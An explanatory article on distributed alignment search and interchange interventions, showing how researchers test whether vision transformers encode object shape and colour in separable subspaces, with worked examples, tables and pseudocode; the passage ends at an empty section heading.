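# Testing Whether Vision Transformers Represent Whole Objects and Their Attributes with Causal Interventions

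## Image patches, objects and attributes

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into equal squares, called patches, and computes with one vector (a list of numbers) for each patch. Objects rarely line up with the grid. A cup may fall across a dozen patches, and the design includes no separate vector for the cup or its colour. A trained network may still represent an object as a unit, with a shape and a colour that can vary separately. To test this, researchers exchange parts of the internal vectors between two images and check whether the network's output changes as predicted. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) reports such tests on networks that classify whether two coloured shapes match.

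### From an image to patch vectors

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design. Cutting an image H pixels high and W pixels wide into squares P pixels on a side gives N = HW/P² patches. Lepori and colleagues used 224 by 224 pixel images and three patch sizes, which give the following numbers of patches.

| Patch side (pixels) | Grid | Patches | Colour values in one patch |
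|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 3,072 |
| 16 | 14 × 14 | 196 | 768 |
| 14 | 16 × 16 | 256 | 588 |

Model names include the model's size and patch side. In "ViT-B/16", ViT stands for vision transformer, B for the "Base" size (12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers) and 16 for the patch side in pixels. ViT-L/14 is the "Large" size (24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers) with 14-pixel patches. Halving the patch side quadruples the number of patches, so smaller patches require more computation.

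The network flattens each patch's colour values into a list and multiplies it by a learned matrix to produce the patch's starting vector. It then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that differs for each place in the grid. Without position embeddings, shuffling the patches would not change the classification. The embeddings contain no information about the two-dimensional layout when training begins, so the network has to learn from data that, in a grid 14 patches wide, patch 15 lies directly below patch 1. The network also adds a class token to the sequence, a vector that belongs to no patch and serves as a summary of the image. With 196 patches and the class token, a ViT-B/16 processes 197 vectors.

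Each layer then has two steps. In the attention step, the network compares every position with every other position and computes, for each one, a set of weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average information from across the image and adds the result to the vector at that position. Each layer of a Base model has twelve attention "heads" that do this in parallel with different learned weightings. In the second step, a small network called the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position's vector separately and adds its output to that vector. Researchers call the running vector at a position the residual stream because every step adds to it. After the last layer, a classifier uses the class token's vector to compute a score for each label.

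At the start, a patch vector in a ViT-B/16 depends only on 256 pixels and a grid position. Only attention moves information between positions, so anything the vector later holds about the rest of an object arrived that way. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* that, because the patch is the smallest unit of computation, any grouping of features into objects has to arise through relations between patches.

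### How the encoders learned

A network that turns images into vectors for some further use is an encoder. Lepori and colleagues took encoders that other groups had already trained on large image collections, a stage called pretraining, and then trained them further on their own tasks. The encoders came from five kinds of pretraining:

- **CLIP.** Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder on 400 million images with their captions, so that the vectors of a true pair become similar and those of mismatched pairs in the same batch become dissimilar.
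- **DINO.** Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, used no labels; a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher", a running average of its own past versions, when the two receive different crops of one image.
- **DINOv2.** Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, combined that objective with a second one, in which the student must match the teacher's output at patches hidden from the student, and trained on 142 million selected images.
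- **Masked autoencoding (MAE).** He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hid about 75% of the patches and trained the network to reconstruct the missing pixels.
- **ImageNet classification.** The network learns to predict human-assigned category labels for photographs, the supervised training that Dosovitskiy and colleagues used.

These objectives reward information about objects to different degrees. A caption such as "the red car" names an object together with its colour, and Li and colleagues suggest that this encourages patches of the same object to cluster. Pixel reconstruction rewards such information less because, as He and colleagues observe, a model can often fill in a missing patch from its neighbours with little understanding of objects or scenes. They hide so many patches at once for this reason. The encoders also differ in training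 data, with 1.28 million images for DINO and MAE and 400 million for CLIP. A difference between two encoders could therefore come from the objective or the scale of training, and comparing the five cannot separate these causes.

### Three claims about a red star

Take an image of a red star beside a blue cross, and suppose that each object covers a block of four patches. It is easy to run together three claims about how a network represents the star:

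- A patch vector contains information about colour or shape.
- Every patch of the star carries information about the whole star.
- The star's shape can change in the representation without its colour changing, and the reverse.

A patch vector almost automatically contains some attribute information. The patch at the top of the star has red pixels, so its vector encodes red before the first layer runs. The vector also encodes part of the outline, a point facing upwards. It cannot yet encode "star", because an arrowhead could have the same tip. A network might leave all four vectors like this, each encoding a colour and part of the outline, but none encoding the shape of the whole object.

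A *whole-object representation* exists when information about an entire object is available at each of the patches the object covers. For the star, even the lower left patch would need a vector that distinguishes stars from other shapes. If attention combined the four fragments only in the class token, the classifier could output "star", but the network would not have a whole-object representation because the star's own patches would still hold fragments. Shape is a better test of this property than colour, because no single patch contains the whole shape, while every patch of an evenly red object already contains red.

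*Disentanglement* concerns how the information is arranged. Lepori and colleagues treat shape and colour as disentangled if one can edit an object's shape without interfering with the colour of either object. A network can contain information about both properties without disentangling them. Suppose first that a network represents a red star as s(star) + c(red). Adding c(blue) − c(red) turns any red object blue without changing its shape. Now suppose the network instead has a separate code for each combination, using four mutually perpendicular vectors: e₁ for a red star, e₂ for a red cross, e₃ for a blue star and e₄ for a blue cross. All four patches of an object can carry its code, so the network has whole-object representations. A simple classifier can identify red objects without error by checking for e₁ or e₂. But the edit that turns a red star blue is e₃ − e₁, and adding it to a red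 cross gives e₂ + e₃ − e₁. A later layer that checks for each of the four codes separately would detect a red cross and a blue star in the same place, and no blue cross.

The opposite failure is also possible, where a network keeps colour and local contour in separate parts of each patch vector, so that a researcher can edit either one alone, but has no patch that represents the star as a star.

*Binding*, a term from cognitive science, is the encoding of which features, or which patches, belong to the same object. Swapping the colours in the example, so that a blue star stands beside a red cross, changes how the features are paired but not which features are present. A network that encoded only the list of features could not tell the two images apart. Li and colleagues ask if the vectors encode whether any two patches belong to the same object. A network could represent whole objects without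 encoding this. In an image with two identical red stars, the vector for each patch might encode "red star" but not which of the two stars the patch belongs to.

### Two same-different tasks

Lepori and colleagues trained their networks on two tasks, in both of which the network answers "same" or "different". The objects come in 16 shapes and 16 colours.

In the *discrimination task*, an image contains two objects, and the right answer is "same" only if they match in both shape and colour. Two red stars are "same", but a red star and a blue star are "different" because their colours differ.

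*Relational match-to-sample* (RMTS) uses four objects in two pairs. One pair, the display pair, always sits in the top left corner, and the other can appear anywhere else. The network has to judge whether the two pairs show the same relation. If the display pair is two red stars and the other pair is two blue crosses, the answer is "same", because the objects within each pair match. Two mismatched pairs also count as "same". If the display pair is two red stars and the other pair is a red star and a blue cross, the answer is "different". The two pairs need not share any colours or shapes, so the task requires judging each pair and then comparing the two judgements. Many animal species manage discrimination, but animals and children under six struggle with RMTS.

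The CLIP and DINOv2 encoders reached at least 97% accuracy on new images in both tasks, but accuracy alone does not show how they solved them. In principle, a network could solve the discrimination task by comparing corresponding patches of the two objects and combining the results, without representing either object as a whole or separating shape from colour. Researchers have to examine a network's internal vectors to find out how it solves the task.

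### Readable information and used information

Researchers usually look for a property inside a network with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict that property from the network's internal vectors. If a probe can predict "red" from the vectors for the star's patches, those vectors contain information about colour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, explains that the network's later layers may never use this information, which can be left over from earlier processing. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the property may be present in a form too complicated for that probe to extract.

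Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can recover information that a language model doesn't need for its task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense so that tense could not help. A probe on one of their models still recovered the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The probe's accuracy was 82.9% when the same kind of model was trained on an equal amount of text with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors with which the networks started. In another comparison, starting from random word vectors cut the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. The same problem could affect the vision encoders here. Pretraining on captions encourages an encoder to represent colour, whether or not it uses colour when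 it later compares two shapes.

Recent work on vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, suggests that unused information is common. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, give the example of a model that answers "green" about a red traffic light. They asked two models about the colour, material and shape of objects and probed for the correct answer whenever a model got it wrong. They estimate that the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. They also derived lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0% to allow for mistakes by the probes. When they increased the models' attention to the object in question, errors with detectable evidence were corrected at twice the rate of the others, which supports the view that the models could have used the evidence. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports a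 similar mismatch in six models. On images where the answers were insensitive to visual changes, probes on the models' vision encoders could detect an alteration, but the alteration changed the answer in only 2% to 11% of cases.

Showing that a network uses a piece of information requires an intervention, which means changing that information inside the network and checking whether the output changes to match. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used both a probe and an intervention on one model, with pairs of pictures such as a normal ostrich and one edited to have three legs. The model usually gave the familiar count for the edited picture. In about half of those errors, a probe on at least one middle layer assigned more than 50% probability to the true count. The researchers then ran the model on the normal picture and replaced the internal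 vector at the last position of the prompt with the corresponding vector from the edited picture. This had little effect on the answer in the middle layers, but the effect more than tripled at layer 27 of 36. Because the intervention changed only one position, the weak effect in earlier layers does not rule out that the model was using information at other positions, such as the image patches.

In their RMTS experiments, Lepori and colleagues trained a probe on a CLIP encoder to predict, from the patches of one pair of objects, whether that pair matched. The probe's accuracy reached its ceiling at around layer 5 and stayed there through the rest of the network. They then added the probe's direction for "different" to the vectors of a matching pair. At layer 5 this reliably made the network respond as if the pair did not match. In deeper layers the same intervention mostly failed, although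 the probe was just as accurate there, so its accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference between layers. The network may have copied the judgement to other positions by then, since attention from the objects to background patches rises steeply in those layers.

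## How interchange interventions and distributed alignment search work

In the RMTS experiment, Lepori and colleagues changed a network's judgement by adding a direction that a probe had found. A probe is trained to read a property, so its direction may differ from the one that later layers use. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns directions from how changing them affects the network's output. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. Researchers write down an algorithm that the network might implement, and DAS searches an internal vector for a part that plays the role of one of the algorithm's variables. If it finds one, exchanging that part between two inputs changes the network's answer in the way the algorithm predicts.

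### The algorithm and its alignment with the network

The hypothesised algorithm is expressed as a high-level causal model, a set of named variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. For the discrimination task, Lepori and colleagues' model has variables for the shape and colour of each object. Its rules compare the two shapes, compare the two colours, and return "same" if both match. A neural network is also a causal model in this sense, with neurons as its variables and weights that supply the rules.

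Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a smaller example, the logical AND of two inputs, P and Q, each either true (T) or false (F). In their algorithm, V₁ copies P, V₂ copies Q, and V₃ is T only if V₁ and V₂ are both T.

An alignment pairs each variable in the algorithm with some part of the network, and includes a function τ that translates the network's values into the algorithm's. For inputs and outputs, τ follows from how the network encodes its data. In the AND example, an input of 1 means T, an input of 0 means F, and an output above zero means T. For V₁ and V₂, the alignment is a hypothesis that needs testing.

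The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's variables gives the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops the general theory, which covers DAS and other methods that intervene on a network's internal values.

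### Exchanging values between two inputs

An interchange intervention runs a model on one input, the base, while replacing some internal values with those it computes for another input, the source. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. They hypothesise that the network adds the first two, stores the sum at some location, and then adds the third. If so, with (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, replacing the stored sum 3 with 9 should give 9 + 3 = 12. To test this, they copy the network's activations at that location from the source run into the base run. An output of 12 supports the hypothesis. If the location held only the first number, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it held the total of all three, the output would be 15.

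Replacement values could also come from random noise or a constant. A real source input has the advantage that each component takes only values it would have for some input, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that study the internals of language models. The combination of values may still be one that no input produces, because some values come from the base and others from the source.

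A single exchange could succeed by luck, so researchers repeat it over many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of exchanges after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For one variable and n possible inputs,

IIA = (1/n²) Σ [ τ(network's output on b after the exchange from s) = algorithm's output on b after the exchange from s ]

The sum runs over every base b and source s, and the bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. Exchanging k variables at once, each from its own source, gives nᵏ⁺¹ combinations, so in practice researchers test a sample.

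The choice of pairs affects what the score means. Mueller and colleagues use the example of a language model that adds two-digit numbers, where the algorithm has a variable for whether to carry a one. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which has no carry, the algorithm's answer changes from 42 to 32. If the source were 18 + 26, which has a carry like the base, the predicted answer would stay at 42, and an exchange that had no effect would count as a success. A test set therefore needs many pairs for which the predicted answer changes and rival hypotheses predict different answers.

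IIA also compares only final outputs and, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out, does not check the algorithm's variables or rules directly. This makes intermediate scores hard to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to compute "(A and B) or C" from three comparisons between its input symbols. Using DAS to look for the final answer partway through the network, they found a location with an IIA of about 0.78. When they sorted the inputs by which exchanges succeeded, one group consisted mainly of inputs for which "A and B" was false. For these inputs the answer is simply C, so a location that encodes only C gives the same results as one that encodes the answer.

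### The AND network in numbers

The network in Geiger and colleagues' example has two inputs x₁ and x₂, two hidden neurons H₁ and H₂, and one output O. Its first layer of weights rotates the input by 20 degrees:

H₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

H₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

O = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8

With cos 20° ≈ 0.940 and sin 20° ≈ 0.342, the four possible inputs give these values:

| Input (P, Q) | H₁ | H₂ | O | Answer |
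|---|---|---|---|---|
| (F, F) | 0 | 0 | −1.800 | F |
| (T, F) | 0.940 | 0.342 | −0.518 | F |
| (F, T) | −0.342 | 0.940 | −1.202 | F |
| (T, T) | 0.598 | 1.282 | 0.079 | T |

All four answers are right, but the natural alignment, which matches H₁ to V₁ and H₂ to V₂, is wrong. We can show this by testing the match between H₁ and V₁, with (F, T) as the base and (T, T) as the source. In the algorithm, V₁ changes to T while V₂ stays T, so the predicted answer is T. In the network, H₁ changes from −0.342 to 0.598 while H₂ stays at 0.940. The output is 0.598 + 0.940 − 1.8 ≈ −0.26, which means F instead of the predicted T.

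The trouble is that each neuron mixes the two inputs. Rotating the hidden vector back by 20 degrees separates them again:

Y₁ = H₁ cos 20° + H₂ sin 20°

Y₂ = −H₁ sin 20° + H₂ cos 20°

Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees turns the base's (−0.342, 0.940) into (0, 1) and the source's (0.598, 1.282) into (1, 1). Replacing the base's Y₁ with the source's gives (1, 1), and rotating this forward by 20 degrees gives hidden values of 0.598 and 1.282. The output is 0.598 + 1.282 − 1.8 ≈ 0.08, which means T, as the algorithm predicts.

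Exchanging Y₁ works for every pair because Y₁ always equals x₁ and Y₂ always equals x₂. The result is the hidden vector of a real input, with P from the source and Q from the base. By contrast, exchanging H₁ produced (0.598, 0.940), which matches none of the four rows in the table.

Yet the wrong alignment fails on only one of the 16 ordered pairs for each of V₁ and V₂, so its IIA is 93.75%. An alignment that mixes two variables can therefore score high if the output rarely depends on the difference.

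### The general formula

In a larger network, the same steps apply to a vector h with d numbers, such as the residual stream at one image patch. Let R be an orthogonal d × d matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without stretching it. Researchers assign some of the rotated coordinates to each variable they want to exchange and leave the rest unassigned. The *distributed interchange intervention* replaces h(b), the vector for the base, with

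h* = R⁻¹ ( P₀ R h(b) + P₁ R h(s₁) + … + Pₖ R h(sₖ) )

Pⱼ keeps the coordinates assigned to variable j and sets all others to zero, and P₀ does the same for the unassigned coordinates. The network then continues from h* as usual. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) formally derives this kind of intervention, which the original work did not do.

"Distributed" means that the information is spread across neurons. Each rotated coordinate is a weighted sum of all d neurons, so a variable can occupy one coordinate while affecting every neuron, and one neuron can contribute to several variables. Earlier searches assumed that each variable had its own group of neurons.

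With one source, the formula has a shorter form. If the columns of a d × k matrix U are the k directions to exchange, then

h* = h(b) + U Uᵀ ( h(s) − h(b) )

The exchange adds to the base vector the part of the difference, source minus base, that lies in the chosen subspace. Any other set of perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same subspace gives the same result, so the search learns a subspace, and the individual directions inside it have no special meaning. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes a version of DAS that learns only U, the matrix of these unit vectors, instead of a full rotation. For a vector of 768 numbers and a subspace of 64 dimensions, U has 49,152 entries, while a full rotation has 589,824.

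### Learning the rotation

In the AND network, undoing the 20-degree turn gives the right rotation at once. For a trained network nobody knows it in advance, and DAS finds it by gradient descent. The loss is

L(R) = Σ CE( network's output on b after the exchange from s, algorithm's output on b after the exchange from s )

with the sum over the training pairs. CE is the cross-entropy, which here equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the algorithm's answer. It is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. Minimising the loss therefore pushes R towards a rotation under which exchanges have the predicted effects.

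Training changes only R, while the network and the algorithm stay frozen. Gradients pass through the network's later layers to reach R without changing those layers' weights. An older method, introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021), used the same kind of loss to train the network itself to match the algorithm. The paper's AND network answered every input correctly but had an IIA of 81.25%, and one update to its weights raised this to 100%. DAS can't change the network's weights, so a high score has to come from structure already in the network, although a large enough layer can contain usable structure by chance even when its weights are random.

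A training example from *pyvene*, a software library for interventions (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), illustrates one step. The base is "The capital of Spain is" and the source is "The capital of Italy is". The exchange affects one direction in the vector for a single word, and the target is "Rome". If the network still gives "Madrid" a high probability, the loss is large and the update changes that direction.

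Wu and colleagues also compared DAS with a linear probe on the same problem. They gave the language model Pythia-6.9B a name followed by "walked because", which it had to continue with "he" or "she". The probe recovered the gender with 100% accuracy from nearly every layer and word position they examined. DAS, limited to one dimension, succeeded at far fewer of them.

### The equality experiment

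The main experiment in the DAS paper uses a task with the same logical structure as RMTS but no images. The input is four objects (w, x, y, z), each represented by a random vector. The answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and "false" for (A, B, C, C). Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on 1.92 million examples, and it reached 100% accuracy on new examples.

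They then tested three algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. The first computes whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the results. The second stores only the relation between w and x, and the third stores only the identity of w. The table gives the IIA in the first hidden layer.

| Neurons in layer | Dimensions per variable | Both relations | First relation only | Identity of first object |
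|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Brute-force search over neurons | | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Closest neuron-aligned alternative | | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The algorithm with both relations fits almost perfectly, while the one that stores the first object's identity fits no better than chance. In the third layer, the IIA for both relations falls to between 0.49 and 0.53. The network has probably combined the two relations into its answer by then, so they can no longer be exchanged separately.

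These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs. Overfitting is unlikely to explain them, since the rotation has at most 1,024 entries and Geiger and colleagues trained it on 640,000 examples. The perfect score depends on giving each of the two variables eight dimensions, which together fill the layer of 16 neurons. With two dimensions each, the score is still 0.97.

The comparison with individual neurons is weaker than it appears in the table, because neither baseline shows the best result that exchanging whole neurons could achieve. The brute-force search tried only groups of adjacent neurons, out of about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons from 32. The "closest" baseline matches each coordinate of the learned rotation to a single neuron, without any further training.

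Mueller and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a mask to select the best neurons. They found DAS the strongest method overall. Its rotation usually helped, but selecting whole neurons sometimes worked as well or better. In one task, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 answered multiple-choice science questions, and the variable was the position of the right answer. At the best layer, DAS reached an IIA of 88% on Gemma-2 and 84% on Llama-3.1, compared with 80% and 82% for the neuron masks. In an addition task, where the variable was the carry, DAS did better than the masks on Llama-3.1 (65% against 58%) but worse on Gemma-2 (35% against 43%).

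### What a relation variable contained

In the other experiment in the DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first of the two differing words entails the second.

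DAS found a perfect match for this algorithm in layer 9, using 256 of the vector's 768 dimensions for each variable. The closest neuron-aligned alternative scored 0.51. This match alone does not show that BERT computes the relation between the two words and stores the result in those 256 dimensions.

To check this, Geiger and colleagues ran a second search inside the subspace they had found. They kept the first rotation fixed and trained another on top of it to look for the identity of a single word in half of the subspace's dimensions. The IIA was 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the apparent relation variable was a "data structure" holding the identities of the two words.

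A search for a subspace that encodes a relation between two words can instead find one that holds the words themselves. Suppose a subspace holds the pair "taxi, car" and a later layer computes whether one word entails the other. Exchanging the subspace replaces both words, and the later layer then computes the relation for the new pair. The output changes exactly as it would if the subspace had held only "entails" or "does not entail". A successful exchange shows that a subspace contains enough information to determine the variable's value, but the subspace may contain much more. To claim that it encodes a relation, researchers also have to check whether it holds the related items, from which a later layer could compute the relation.

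The same check gave the opposite result in the equality network, where a search for the first object's identity inside the subspace for the first relation gave 0.50 to 0.51. This fits the failure to find that identity anywhere in the layer, and it supports the view that the network had already reduced the pair to "equal" or "unequal". However, a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because DAS would miss an identity encoded in a way that no rotation can isolate.

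The BERT scores also come from training pairs, and overfitting is a more serious possibility here because the rotation has about 590,000 entries and Geiger and colleagues trained it on 24,000 examples for the algorithm with two variables and 10,000 for each of the others.

### Choosing the size of the subspace

Standard DAS takes the number of dimensions k as given. A subspace that is too small misses part of the variable, as in the equality network, where one dimension gave 0.88 and eight gave 1.00. A subspace that is too large may overwrite information that should have been kept from the base. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers have to search for k by hand. For a vector with 1,024 numbers, a complete search would require training 1,024 rotations for each layer and position.

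Boundless DAS, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced, learns the size together with the rotation. Each variable receives a block of neighbouring rotated coordinates, and the edges of the block are adjustable numbers. For a block between the boundaries b₁ and b₂, coordinate i has the weight

mᵢ = sigmoid((i − b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ − i)/β)

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. During training, each coordinate is a weighted average of its source value, with weight mᵢ, and its base value, with weight 1 − mᵢ. This makes the boundaries trainable, since gradient descent cannot adjust an all-or-nothing choice. The temperature β falls during training, so the weights change more abruptly at the boundaries. With boundaries at 0 and 10, coordinate 12 has a weight mᵢ of about 0.12 when β = 1 and practically zero when β = 0.1.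 For the final test, the researchers round every weight to 0 or 1.

Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the task of judging whether a price lies between two limits. An algorithm that checks the price against one limit reached an IIA of 0.90, and one that checks both reached 0.86. Two others peaked lower, at 0.70 for one that uses the midpoint of the range and 0.72 for one that stores the range as a single variable. Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly, so the two better algorithms fit about as well as they could, given its errors. Each variable needed only 5% to 10% of the vector's dimensions.

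They also measured the IIA of a random rotation as a baseline. At one location, the algorithm with both limits scored 0.53 with a random rotation, compared with 0.83 with a trained one. The baseline was higher for the two lower-scoring algorithms, at about 0.60, because the right answer changes less often in their test pairs. A score of 0.70 for either of them is therefore only about 0.10 above the baseline. A rotation trained on one price range also worked on another, with an IIA of 0.94 on the original range and 0.95 on the new one.

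Lepori and colleagues set the subspace size in their vision transformers in a third way. They trained a mask with a separate score for every rotated coordinate, so the selected coordinates need not be adjacent, and training does not have to shift a boundary past one coordinate to reach the next. The set of subspaces the method can find stays the same, because a rotation can already place any directions next to each other.

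Their loss includes a penalty on the number of selected coordinates, weighted by 0.001. Without it, the loss would not discourage the mask from keeping coordinates that don't affect the output. They lowered the temperature to 0.005 during training and rounded the mask to zeros and ones for testing. They trained a new rotation and mask for each property at each layer.

All these versions assume that a rotation can separate the variables, but *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear maps substantially improved results in that competition.

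### The procedure in pseudocode

The pseudocode below follows the version with a learned mask, for one variable X and one vector of d numbers. The symbol ∘ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Fixing the mask m at k ones and setting λ to zero gives standard DAS, and computing m from two boundaries gives Boundless DAS.

```
GIVEN
  network N, with all weights frozen
  high-level causal model H, with variable X
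  the layer and position of the vector h
  training pairs and test pairs (base, source)

START
  R      = random orthogonal matrix, d × d
  scores = d zeros, one per rotated coordinate
  temp   = 1
  λ      = 0.001

PREDICT(base, source)
  x = value of X when H runs on source
  return output of H on base with X set to x

EXCHANGE(base, source, m)
  h_b = vector h when N runs on base
  h_s = vector h when N runs on source
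  y   = (1 − m) ∘ (R h_b) + m ∘ (R h_s)
  return output of N on base with h set to Rᵀ y

TRAIN
  repeat for each epoch
    for each training pair (base, source)
      m    = sigmoid(scores / temp)
      loss = cross_entropy(EXCHANGE(base, source, m),
                           PREDICT(base, source))
             + λ · sum(m)
      update R and scores by gradient descent,
        keeping R orthogonal
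    lower temp

TEST
  m   = 1 where scores > 0, otherwise 0
  IIA = share of test pairs for which the top answer of
        EXCHANGE(base, source, m) equals PREDICT(base, source)
```

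## Searching for separate shape and colour subspaces in image patches

Lepori and colleagues used DAS to test whether a vision transformer represents an object's shape and colour in subspaces of its patch vectors that can be swapped separately. They found such subspaces in the early layers of CLIP and DINOv2 encoders they had trained on the same-different tasks. From layer 5 onwards, swaps at the same patches succeeded no more often than chance.

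### The algorithm and the images

The high-level causal model for discrimination extracts each object's shape and colour, compares the two shapes and the two colours, and returns "same" only if both match. DAS searches for subspaces that encode the shape and colour variables. If the network follows this algorithm, changing one object's colour inside the network should affect the colour comparison but not the shape comparison. The RMTS version also compares the judgements on the two pairs.

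Combining 16 shapes with 16 colours gives 256 different objects. The colours are noisy, so a network can't solve the task by comparing single pixels. Red pixels, for example, have values drawn from normal distributions with means of 233, 30 and 90 in the red, green and blue channels and a standard deviation of 10 in each. The values are sampled separately for each object, so two red stars have different pixels. Each object is on a white background, inside its own patch or block of four patches, so the researchers know which vectors belong to which object.

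The training, validation and test sets each contain 6,400 images, half "same" and half "different". Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned each encoder on the task for 200 passes through the training set. They ran DAS on the fine-tuned networks because an encoder that has not learned the task gives no "same" or "different" answer that an exchange could change. The results therefore cannot show how far the encoders separated shape from colour before fine-tuning.

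### One colour exchange and one shape exchange

In one example, the base image contains an orange object and a brown object of the same shape, so the right answer is "different". The source is another image that contains a brown object. The exchange should turn the orange object brown:

1. Run the network on the source and record the vectors at the brown object's patches at the chosen layer.
2. Run the network on the base up to the same layer and take the vectors at the orange object's patches.
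3. Rotate both sets of vectors, replace the base's colour coordinates with the source's, and rotate back.
4. Run the remaining layers and read the answer.

In the algorithm, the first object's colour changes from orange to brown, so both comparisons now match and the answer becomes "same". The exchange succeeds if the network's answer also becomes "same". When an object covers four patches, the same rotation and mask apply to all four.

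The correct answer for the source image is also "different", which guards against a subspace that contains the network's answer instead of a colour. Copying that answer from the source would leave the base's answer unchanged, so the exchange would fail.

A shape exchange works the same way. The base contains a cross and a two-circle figure of the same colour, and the source contains another two-circle figure. Replacing the cross's shape coordinates with the source figure's should give the base two matching objects and change the answer to "same".

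Lepori and colleagues also ran exchanges in the opposite direction. The base has two matching objects, and the source has two matching objects of a different colour or shape. Inserting the source's colour or shape into one of the base's objects should change the answer to "different". This direction is easier, because almost any change to one of two matching objects makes them differ.

The table below shows this for colour exchanges. In the first direction, the base has an orange star and a brown star, and the source object is a brown cross. In the second, the base has two orange stars and the source has two brown crosses. The last column assumes equal numbers of exchanges in each direction.

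| What the exchange transfers | Orange star and brown star (predicted: same) | Two orange stars (predicted: different) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | Same | Different | 100% |
| Shape only | Different | Different | 50% |
| Colour and shape together | Different | Different | 50% |
| The source image's verdict | Different | Same | 0% |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Different | Same | 0% |

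An accuracy of 50% can therefore mean that the exchange changes the object in the wrong way. An exchange with no effect scores close to zero, because the predicted answer always differs from the original answer.

The result for transferring colour and shape together depends on the source object being a cross. If it were a brown star, replacing the entire vector would also produce two brown stars, and the exchange would succeed without separating colour from shape. Lepori and colleagues specify the source object's colour for these pairs, but not that its shape must differ. The RMTS exchanges are a stricter test of separation in this respect, because the source object comes from the other pair in the image and will usually differ in shape as well.

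### Training and testing the search

The researchers generated 2,000 pairs of base and source images for each split of the data. They ran 24 searches per encoder on each task, one for each of the two attributes at each of the 12 layers. Each search made 20 passes through the training pairs. Searching all layers of one model took about 250 hours of GPU time.

They measured accuracy on pairs made from test images, so overfitting to the training pairs could not raise the scores. The test images use the same 16 shapes and 16 colours as the training images, so high accuracy does not show that the subspaces work for new shapes or colours.

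### Accuracy by layer

The layers of a Base model are numbered 0 to 11. In the early layers of the CLIP encoder with 16-pixel patches, exchanges of shape and of colour both succeeded for discrimination and RMTS. From layer 5 onwards, exchanges at the object's patches performed at chance or worse. Lepori and colleagues plot the accuracy at each layer but do not list the values. In a control that used vectors from the wrong object in the source image, accuracy did not rise above chance.

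DINOv2 gave similar results, and the researchers describe its object representations as "highly disentangled".

In RMTS, accuracy stayed at around 50% in the deeper layers. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the exchange may be transferring the network's final answer there. They made each RMTS source image by editing one object. In about half of the cases, this edit gives the source the opposite answer to the base, so copying the source's answer produces the predicted change. In the other half, the two images have the same answer, so copying it changes nothing and the exchange fails. The 50% accuracy is therefore not evidence that shape and colour are still separable in those layers.

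### What "independent" means

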